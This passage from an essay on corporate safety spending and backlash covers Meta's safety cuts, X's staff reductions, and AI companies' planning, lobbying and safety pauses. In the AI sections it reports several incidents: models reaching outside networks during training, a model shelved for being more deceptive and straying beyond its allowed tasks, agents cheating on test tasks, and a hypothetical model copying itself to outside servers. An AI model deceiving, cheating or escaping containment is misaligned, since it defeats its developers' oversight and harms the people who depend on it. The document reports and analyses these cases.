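These documents may not be representative, because Haugen and the plaintiffs chose them and nobody has assembled a matching list of proposals that executives accepted. Meta says its critics quote selectively and points out, correctly, that it paid for the research. But a company that studies the harm it does produces evidence for the people suing it, which gives it a reason to avoid such research. TEPCO's staff knew this when they worried about disclosing their tsunami estimates. In September 2025 two former Meta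 researchers told a Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had restricted studies of children using virtual reality. Meta denied it and said it had approved nearly 180 studies in that division since 2022, including some on young people's safety.

### Cuts when the pressure changed

Facebook took special precautions before the 2020 election, such as limiting the spread of some inflammatory posts. Haugen said that it reversed them once the vote was over and broke up the team responsible for election safety, shortly before rioters attacked the Capitol in January 2021. Facebook replied that it had kept some of the measures and moved the team's members into a larger group.

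Pressure from investors led to bigger cuts. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, as growth stalled and the company spent heavily on virtual reality. It announced 11,000 redundancies in November and another 10,000 in March 2023, and by the end of that year it had about 23% fewer employees than in September 2022. CNBC reported that the redundancies included more than 100 jobs in trust, integrity and responsibility, and at least 16 people who worked on well-being at Instagram. Meta nevertheless continued to say that 40,000 people worked on safety and security. Either it protected this work almost completely, with contractors making up most of the total, or it stopped updating the number.

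Facebook began paying outside organisations to check viral claims in December 2016, a month after the presidential election that started its troubles. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the programme would end in the United States. Notes written by users would replace it, and the company would relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. He said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased, and described the 2024 election as a cultural turning point towards free speech. Trump had threatened him with prison the year before, and told a reporter that Zuckerberg was "probably" responding to such threats.

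Zuckerberg may also have meant what he said. He defended free expression in a speech in October 2019, when that position was unpopular in Washington, and in 2024 he complained to a House committee that the Biden administration had pressed the company to remove posts about COVID-19. If he was sincere, the company adopted the 2016 programme under pressure and he returned to his own preference by ending it, but under either explanation the safety measure lasted about as long as the pressure did.

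Cost is a poor explanation for Meta's decision to end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The saving was small, since the company had put only a little over $100 million into fact-checking by 2022. Meta kept the programme in other countries for the time being, including in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act lets regulators fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

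Work on child safety, by contrast, expanded. Meta introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024, with automatic privacy settings and limits on messages from strangers. Politicians in both parties were angry about harm to children, and dozens of states were suing Meta. Companies shifted safety spending towards whatever politicians were angry about at the time, and away from work that had begun to attract anger itself, such as fact-checking.

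### Juries and attorneys general in 2026

Congress never passed a child safety law in response to Haugen. The Senate approved one by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it. A 1996 law, Section 230, also protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided that protection by suing over the design of the products, including endless feeds and autoplaying videos.

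On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms, and ordered it to pay $375 million. The state had wanted about $2.1 billion, but the jury awarded the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation (Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026)). The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube, which Google owns, negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended $3 million more as punishment, a total roughly equal to what Meta earns in an hour. Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). Both companies said they would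 appeal.

In August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment, prevention and other services, bringing its total in the state to $942 million. Meta makes about $60 billion a year in profit, and its shares fell by less than half of 1% in after-hours trading, Ortutay and Yu (2026) reported in *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*. The judge refused to order full age verification for Meta alone, partly because it would be unfair to burden Meta and not its competitors.

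The large settlement came from the states acting together. A federal trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Eight days later, with Zuckerberg still expected to testify, Meta settled with the attorneys general of most states. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day. Reports of the total range from $17 billion to $18 billion, apparently because the higher figure includes a separate deal with Texas (Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)).

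According to Meta (2026), only about $12.7 billion is certain, payable over ten years. That averages $1.3 billion a year, or about 2% of its 2025 profit. The total is close to the $13 billion that Facebook said it spent on safety between 2016 and 2021. Most of the money counts as backlash, because elected officials extracted it and it goes to the states, not to the families who sued. Meta earned roughly $270 billion in profit from 2019, when managers refused Ginsberg his 24 people, through 2025. A company that looked only at these sums could conclude that the refusal was profitable.

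The settlement's rules on design may cost more than the payment. Users under 18 in the participating states get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Direct messages are exempt from these time limits. Meta must also ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, six years after Zuckerberg overruled his staff on them. It must pay for an independent auditor and, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

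Meta will pay the states the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and make matching payments. If they do, Meta's own limit also falls to one hour per app and its night block lengthens to nine hours. Meta argues that restricted teenagers will just move to another app. This argument has some merit, because it describes the free-riding problem that kept oil companies from buying a well cap, and it helps explain why Meta did not impose such limits on itself. But the arrangement also lets Meta describe part of its own penalty as its competitors' responsibility, and Meta pays nothing extra if they decline. A researcher told Scientific American that YouTube and TikTok have every reason to join, since the states may otherwise sue them next.

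Meta may still have to pay more. Its settlement with the states does not affect thousands of similar cases brought by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube settled with one Kentucky school district in May for undisclosed sums, and 1,200 other districts were still suing, Fortune (2026) reported.

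### Twitter under a new owner

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, took it private and later renamed it X. He thought the old management had suppressed legitimate opinions, and he cut the staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 within six months. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to ask X what had happened to its safety staff. The findings are better evidence than Meta's totals because X had to break the numbers down. The eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* gives the cuts as percentages, and The Independent published the headcounts.

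| Trust and safety workers worldwide | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees and contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

Contract moderators were 64% of the total before the cuts and 81% afterwards. Excluding all moderators, the number of staff fell by 63%, from 1,342 to 493. The headline 30% cut therefore understates the loss of people who build safety tools and write policies. A company could lose most of them while its published total barely changed, so Meta's steady 40,000 doesn't rule out a similar loss. X also reinstated 6,100 banned accounts, which the regulator understood to be Australian, including 194 suspended for hateful conduct.

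Advertisers did punish X. In July 2023 Musk said that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half. That November IBM, Apple, Disney and others stopped advertising there after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and a campaign group found advertisements beside pro-Nazi content. X depended on a small number of famous brands, so a boycott like the one that had barely affected Facebook was a serious threat to X. It is impossible to tell how much of the loss came from the staff cuts, since Musk's posts were reason enough for advertisers to leave.

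Musk did not rebuild X's safety staff to win back advertisers. He told those who were leaving, in obscene terms, to go away, and in August 2024 X sued an advertisers' federation, accusing it of organising an illegal boycott. The federation closed its brand safety programme within days. Lawsuits of this kind are deflection, because they make it riskier to criticise the company without changing its service. Backlash changes a firm's behaviour only if the person in charge minds the loss, and Musk was willing to lose money and no outside shareholder could remove him.

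Regulators moved more slowly than advertisers. Australia's eSafety Commissioner fined X A$610,500 in October 2023 for failing to answer questions about child sexual abuse material, and a court sided with the commissioner a year later. The European Commission opened an investigation into X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later over misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. Neither fine was for cutting safety staff, which is legal almost everywhere.

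### Germany and Myanmar

Facebook's spending also varied with how much each country could hurt it. In 2017 Germany passed a law that allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to deal with illegal posts. Platforms generally had 24 hours to deal with the obvious cases. By 2018 Facebook had more than 1,200 reviewers in Germany, for about 30 million users.

Facebook had about 18 million users in Myanmar, and for many people there it was the same thing as the internet. Activists and researchers had warned the company since 2013 that people were using the platform to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Reuters found that Facebook had two reviewers who could read Burmese in early 2015. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators later said that Facebook had been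 a useful instrument for people spreading hate. By mid-2018 the company had about 60 contractors in Malaysia and a few employees in Dublin reviewing Burmese posts, but no staff in Myanmar.

Facebook had about 40 reviewers per million users in Germany and between three and four in Myanmar. The comparison isn't exact, because some reviewers in Germany worked on other languages. German users also bring in far more advertising money, which would attract more spending even without the German law, and a common Burmese typeface made it hard for the company's software to read posts. Still, Facebook started hiring reviewers in Germany when ministers there threatened regulation, while Myanmar's government had no such law and its army was running some of the abusive accounts.

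Facebook eventually responded to the violence in Myanmar. By late 2018 it had raised the number of Burmese reviewers to about 100, banned the army's commander, and admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. The pressure came from the United Nations, journalists and the American senators who questioned Zuckerberg in April 2018. Backlash abroad could thus give victims in a country with a weak regulator some protection, but only after the killings had drawn foreign attention.

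The leaked documents suggest that the imbalance continued. In 2020 Facebook's employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours finding and dealing with false or misleading posts. They spent only 13% of that time on content from outside the United States, where about nine-tenths of its users lived. Facebook said such figures left out its fact-checking partners, most of whom worked abroad. According to the Wall Street Journal, the company spent almost three times as many hours outside the United States on keeping ads from appearing beside objectionable posts as on false or misleading posts. In the 2026 settlement, Meta likewise promised its new limits for teenagers only in the American states and territories that signed.

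## What AI companies say and do about the backlash they expect

The companies building the most capable AI systems are already planning for the backlash that a disaster would bring. Executives at companies including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have privately rehearsed for a public revolt, Curi reported in October 2026. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her it would come within six to twelve months. OpenAI replied that it works through a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

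This is new among the industries considered so far. Managers at Union Carbide, TEPCO and BP badly underestimated the disasters that struck them, an excuse AI executives do not have. If fear of backlash can make firms careful before anything has gone wrong, it should do so in AI.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October as part of its application to sell shares to the public. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of its 335 pages cover risks. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

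Anthropic told investors that even if its own models did no harm, a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes another of the company's warnings, that a safety controversy could do significant damage "regardless of fault or frequency".

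The length of the list proves little. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, and adding one more has no downside, so lawyers include everything they can think of. But the same liability makes the prospectus better evidence than an interview. Chakravorti (2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*) complains that the prospectus neglects the risks to everyone else, and wants a second one for the public. The investors' version is more useful for judging the claim about backlash, though, because under that claim a firm's safety budget should depend on its own losses.

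A backlash that frightened business customers for a year could do Anthropic far more damage than any fine. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from an updated version of the filing that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It had also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over two decades, that would be $45 billion a year, compared with yearly revenue of $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. Customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, but some of the computing contracts require minimum payments. Anthropic also depends heavily on a few large buyers, including SpaceX and Microsoft.

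But those same contracts make caution expensive. A company that has to pay $45 billion a year needs to keep selling, and to do that it needs a better model than its competitors. Mills cites Anthropic's warning that its models may improve faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them.

### Lobbying for the laws that would follow

The executives' planning focuses on members of Congress. According to Curi, they think regulation has no chance of passing now but want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe. This work cannot prevent the first catastrophe, so to that extent it is deflection, although a well-written law might prevent a second.

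The planners also expect obstacles to the backlash. They assume that Democrats will try to shut AI down quickly, but that an ageing Congress will struggle to understand the technology, that the economy depends too much on building data centres, and that too many capable models are already free to download. Each obstacle reduces the backlash they expect, and the last also suggests that the disaster may come from someone else's model.

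Lobbying looks much better than safety to a firm that believes a disaster is likely but that someone else will probably cause it. The invented firm that shares a $1,500 million backlash equally with four others loses $300 million whoever causes the disaster. Its own disaster would cost it another $500 million in damages. If it spends nothing on safety, it has a 2% chance a year of causing one, so even perfect safety would save it no more than $16 million a year. If there is also a 50% chance each year that someone else causes a disaster, lobbying that removed two-thirds of the firm's share of the backlash would save it $100 million a year on those disasters alone. The figures are made up, but an executive who says that a catastrophe is coming whatever his own company does is describing a firm in roughly this position.

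Anthropic is also acting before a disaster happens. Lansing cites a Politico report that it has been quietly promoting its own bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing "more than 50 people". She finds the number revealing, but Anthropic did not invent it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk partly as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and Anthropic (2026) recommended in a June proposal that other rules follow that definition. Lansing also contrasts the company's support for SB 53 with its opposition to SB 1047, a stronger California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The contrast is fair but incomplete, because Anthropic told the governor before the veto that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

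Companies and their leaders have also funded opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged by backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

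The first fund is easy to classify as deflection. The second is harder to classify because the rules it favours might lower the chance of a disaster and would also bind the donor. Neither fund needed a disaster, or the fear of one, to motivate it. State legislatures were already writing AI laws, and a company with billions in revenue has strong reason to care what they contain. Political influence also costs these companies little. Anthropic's $20 million was less than three hours of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spent only about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

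### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

The best evidence of AI companies making sacrifices to prevent a disaster comes from OpenAI. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). A longer list of changes followed in September. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that, during training or testing, models reached outside systems or networks they were not supposed to reach. After its own incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

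In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (2026) says it now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, has its strongest models constantly test the barriers that contain them, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds through a central system. It has also begun writing safety cases, like those British regulators demand for offshore platforms, and it reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. No American law requires OpenAI to write a safety case, and the company does not need a regulator to accept one before going ahead.

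Most of these measures make an accident less likely or stop one early, so they count as safety spending before an incident, not deflection. Eleven days is about 3% of a year's training time, which is a real but not large sacrifice for a company in a close race.

An incident at OpenAI itself prompted the pause. The company had reasons to react that were unrelated to public anger, since a model loose on the internet could also damage its research and systems. But political pressure was also at a peak. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed the call. The pause ended two days after AI executives met President Trump at the White House to sign a set of safety commitments. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have paused for as long under less political pressure. Still, OpenAI did stop, unlike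 the owners of Davis-Besse, who kept their reactor running despite evidence of a problem.

At the end of September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was allowed to do.

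Customer demand is enough to explain this decision. Businesses that let a model work unsupervised on their accounts or code don't want one that misleads them or goes into other files. A company that ships such a model loses sales to competitors, as a scanner maker would if its machines needed higher doses than theirs. So the shelving is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a finished product, but weak evidence that it did so for fear of politicians. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the wait was about a month or a little longer. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

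### Auditors promised to the White House

Six AI companies agreed to outside audits under government pressure. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments with President Trump, who two weeks earlier had called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors will check.

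Most of these companies could have hired auditors years ago. All six signed on a date set by the White House, which suggests that they were responding to the government rather than to their own fear of what might follow a disaster. They may even have signed partly to avoid something stricter. But a commitment that binds all the main competitors at once overcomes the free-riding problem better than any of them could alone.

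Anthropic seems to see the matter the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the industry, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it whatever others do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Hosting evaluators requires a little money and some loss of privacy, but waiting means losing ground to competitors, so Anthropic wants a law to impose the wait on everyone. The theory of shared backlash predicts this behavior from a firm that is sincerely afraid but does not want to bear the burden alone.

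### Releases and cheating

Competition has continued to set the pace of releases. On 2 November Anthropic warned in its updated prospectus that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy, for AI that dramatically speeds up progress in AI. A week later it released Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model. The release broke no promise, because the threshold concerns how the company uses AI in its own research and brings extra safety rules, not a ban. But stopping would be hard. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. Those rivals are a more immediate threat to the company than a backlash, which is still only a possibility.

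The companies' models do not behave about equally well, as they ought to if a shared fear were driving the companies' safety work. The security company Gray Swan (2026) reported in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often AI agents cheated on their tasks in 25 test scenarios.

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
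| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One Google model had one of the better results and another had the worst, cheating nearly eight times as often. Google has one reputation to protect, so fear of public anger cannot explain the difference. Price and age are likelier reasons, because the worse model is from an earlier generation and is one of the faster, cheaper models that Google calls "Flash". Offshore drillers were similarly uneven, with a better record in European waters than in American ones.

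SpaceX's result may have more to do with its owner, Elon Musk, who let advertisers leave Twitter rather than rebuild its safety staff. This is only a guess, since we can't infer a company's motives from one test of one model.

Cheating on a task is also different from causing a disaster. A model that never cheats could still help a criminal, and a capable model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. But customers notice cheating, so one would expect safety work to pay for itself there. Even so, one company has nearly eliminated cheating, while it still occurs in half of another's runs.

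### What the companies spend on safety

Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on safety. American accounting rules do not require firms to report it separately, so it is included in research and development. Press accounts of Anthropic's filing give figures for revenue, cash and computing but none for safety, although Anthropic told investors that companies like itself "must invest in safety and alignment".

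The closest thing to a safety budget was OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The team broke up in May 2024. Fortune reported, citing several people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. A few months later Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the number of staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and his count is more than two years old and covers only one kind of safety work at one company.

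Estimates for the other companies are weaker still. Google does not publish an estimate for its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. In 2023 Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* multiplied guesses at the size of the leading companies' safety teams by typical pay, which gave a total of tens of millions of dollars a year. In 2025 he counted about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety across companies, universities and charities. If all of them had worked for AI companies at a cost of $1 million each per year, the total would have been $600 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic alone now earns in a year at its third-quarter rate.

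Both calculations leave out computing, which may well cost more than the staff, and both are out of date because companies have grown very fast since. A third measure is the share of AI publications that are about safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) put it at only 1% to 3%, and asked companies to give safety at least a third of their AI research budgets. Companies do not publish all their research, so the share of papers could overstate or understate how much of it is on safety.

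Even with full access to a company's accounts, the total for safety spending would depend on what counts as safety. Training that stops a model from deceiving people, for example, also makes it more useful. Meta could count its reviewers, but its totals were still inconsistent. The biggest drawback of caution for a company is probably delay, which appears in no budget. OpenAI stopped training for eleven days and lost a month on GPT-6.1 Astra, and these delays are better documented than any sum of money and easier for an outsider to check.

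In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations to charities under its giving programme. Some of that money may pay for safety research, but the charge was not for preventing accidents with Claude, so it doesn't belong in a safety budget.

### Whether the warnings are a tactic

Some critics say the companies' warnings are a commercial strategy. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry leader wants rules that keep competitors out. Lansing makes a milder version of the charge from the opposite political direction. She thinks Anthropic's openness about danger is good publicity because it reassures a suspicious public, and that the company wants to keep control over how AI rules are written.

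There is some truth to this. Anthropic markets itself to businesses as the careful choice, and a company that helps draft a law will rarely draft one it cannot accept. A company with $131 billion, Mowshowitz's figure for Anthropic, can also meet a requirement for audits and evaluators more easily than one with a few million.

Some suspect AI companies of seeking rules that shut out newcomers. The reply is that the rules would fall mainly on the companies asking for them. Anthropic told investors that the measures it supports would apply to itself and could slow its growth, and that regulators might give it more trouble than its competitors because it discloses more. Its June proposal includes a threshold of more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development, which would exempt small firms. Rules meant to shut out newcomers would normally burden those firms. The proposal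 could still hurt a mid-sized competitor that has just passed the threshold, so some suspicion remains.

The filing also counts against the idea that Anthropic exaggerates the danger whenever doing so is useful. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. A month later, the company told investors that "concerns have been raised" about existential risks. Mowshowitz thinks it was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to look like a normal business. If alarm were the company's selling point, it would be strange to tone it down in a share sale, though Anthropic may be tailoring its message to each audience. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives updated terms that put the company's own proceeds at between $56 billion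 and $63 billion.

Anthropic would say that it invests in safety out of conviction. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anyone who believes that has a far better reason to be careful than the prospect of a hostile hearing in Congress. The company's structure gives its leaders some freedom to act on such beliefs. It is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. A special share will give the founders 50.1% of most shareholder votes, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will in time choose most of the directors. Outside investors will therefore find it hard to make the founders cut safety work, and equally hard to make them do more of it, as Meta's shareholders found with Zuckerberg.

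Sincere concern about safety does not have to make a company cautious about releases, though. Anthropic says that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for companies that care about safety to be at the front. If that is right, falling behind is itself a danger, and a sincere person could approve the same launch as a cynical one. A sacrifice that a cynic would not make would tell them apart, and Anthropic has made at least one.

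### Punishment without a disaster

In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Nolan reports that the company objected to uses including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it. A divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases.

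A firm that only wanted to avoid political trouble would have given in. The refusal may have pleased some customers and many of the company's own staff, but it lost Anthropic the goodwill of a government that could hurt it in several other ways. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company fears investigations, selectively applied rules, worse treatment in government contracts and visa difficulties for its staff could follow. Anthropic says it still expects to keep speaking out on AI policy and backing political groups.

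In this case safety work provoked political anger, the reverse of the usual argument that anger leads firms to work on safety. TEPCO's managers feared a similar reaction to tsunami defences, though from residents who would think the plant dangerous. Anthropic's critics are politicians who think it too cautious, but the effect on a company's decisions is much the same. If safety advocacy brings losses of its own, a firm that fears politicians has a reason to do less of it, or at least to do it quietly.

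The second surprise came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's order on testing models before release disclaimed any licensing requirement.

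No disaster had happened, so these restrictions are not backlash in the ordinary sense, but they caused the kind of loss that backlash is supposed to threaten. The financial loss was bearable. At the average rate for that quarter, Anthropic's entire revenue over 19 days would have been about $2.4 billion, and the two models could have brought in only part of that.

Whether the restrictions encourage safety depends on what would have prevented them. If officials act because a model is powerful, careful and careless developers with equally powerful models lose the same amount, and neither gains by being careful. If officials lift the restrictions when a company shows its model is safe, the incentive is stronger than any fear of backlash, because the reward comes within weeks and goes to the company that did the work. Companies could not easily tell which system they faced. The Information reported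 in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

Some of the existing anger at the industry is unrelated to accidents. Ortutay notes that Anthropic lists opposition to data centres among its risks, because communities object to the land, water and electricity the centres use. A company could prevent every catastrophe and still face this opposition. Publicity or payments to affected towns would reduce it more than safer models would.

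Anthropic told investors that regulators had already used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny, and might go on treating it more strictly than "less transparent competitors". It also conceded that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete" and that people had got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). TEPCO had found silence safer, but for a company selling shares, hiding a known weakness from investors can be riskier than disclosing it. Several of Anthropic's competitors, including the makers of many freely downloadable models, are not selling shares in the United States and so do not have this reason to disclose.

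## What the other industries predict for AI companies

Safety work increased most clearly at American nuclear plants, where a regulator closed reactors, and at CT scanner makers, whose customers would pay for lower doses. Other firms had as much reason to fear public anger but did less, or acted only when ordered to. The table compares the cases on five conditions that should affect how a firm responds to the threat of backlash, with AI companies in the last row.

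| Industry | Can the public trace blame to one firm? | Do other firms share the backlash? | Can an authority shut firms down? | Do buyers reward safety? | Is deflection cheap? | What happened to safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chemical makers | Yes | Yes, until about 1990 | Rarely | No | Yes | No totals; perhaps fewer accidents, but no faster cuts in pollution |
| American nuclear operators | Yes | Yes, heavily | Yes, and it did | No, but steady running pays | No | Rose sharply for at least a decade |
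| TEPCO before 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the regulator was lenient | No | Yes | Managers postponed tsunami defences |
| Offshore drillers | Yes | Briefly | Yes, for months | No | Yes | $1 billion for containment; prevention came mostly from new rules |
| CT scanner makers | No, hospitals made the mistake | Little | It can hold up new products | Yes | Yes, but safety sold machines | Safety patents rose by between 36% and 110% |
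| Social media companies | Partly | Little until 2026 | No | Rarely | Yes | Rose after scandals; some of it fell when the pressure changed |
| AI companies | Depends on the disaster | Probably | It has happened, without clear rules | For everyday failures | Yes | Unknown |

Six cases cannot show how much each condition matters on its own. They are also a biased sample, because industries that avoid disaster by being careful don't become famous examples. But they count against the idea that the prospect of a large enough backlash will make firms careful, since TEPCO had as much to lose as anyone. Chemical makers and nuclear operators both organised because backlash fell on their whole industry, but only the nuclear operators' institute had a regulator's support.

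### Where AI companies stand

Whether the public could trace an AI disaster to one company would depend on how it happened. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Its developer would almost certainly be blamed. But a criminal might use a modified copy of a freely downloadable model, and EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that it can be hard to prove AI had any part in a cyberattack. Some contributions would be even harder to trace. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?* that a company that publishes the details of a strong model may lead competitors to rush out careless ones, and that nobody could sue it for the harm those models did.

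Backlash after an AI disaster would probably spread across the industry, as Anthropic has warned its investors. Trout compares the danger to Three Mile Island and notes that nuclear accidents strengthened anti-nuclear movements even in countries where no accident had happened, such as Germany and Switzerland. A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out, and other nuclear companies pressed them to settle. AI companies could similarly protect their shared reputation by keeping quiet about one another's failures.

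An authority can stop a release, as Anthropic found in June 2026, but companies don't know what would make it do so again.

Buyers reward safety they can see. Trout argues that stopping a chatbot from inventing facts would give a company a large advantage, because such errors keep banks and other cautious customers away. But customers cannot compare models on how likely they are to help somebody attack a power grid, and most victims of such an attack would have no dealings with the company.

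Besides cheap lobbying, AI companies can deflect backlash in a way chemical makers could not, by persuading the government that it cannot do without them. Trout points out that officials increasingly treat the AI industry as vital to the economy and national security, and that a government that would rescue a company after a disaster is less likely to punish it. On most of these conditions, AI companies resemble social media companies more than nuclear operators.

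### Four predictions

AI companies will probably put more work into preventing visible, embarrassing failures than into preventing rare catastrophes. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, which helps stop chatbots from offending people and makes them more useful. Only one was about building deceptive models on purpose to test safety methods, and none were about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

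The count is only rough support for the prediction. Some of the feedback papers dealt with supervising future models that people could not easily check, and another 19 tried to explain how models work internally, which has little to do with avoiding embarrassment. Companies also leave some research unpublished. In 2026 OpenAI constantly tested its own containment, a kind of work that had produced no papers by 2024. If a new count found more papers on controlling untrustworthy models than on human feedback, that would cast serious doubt on the prediction.

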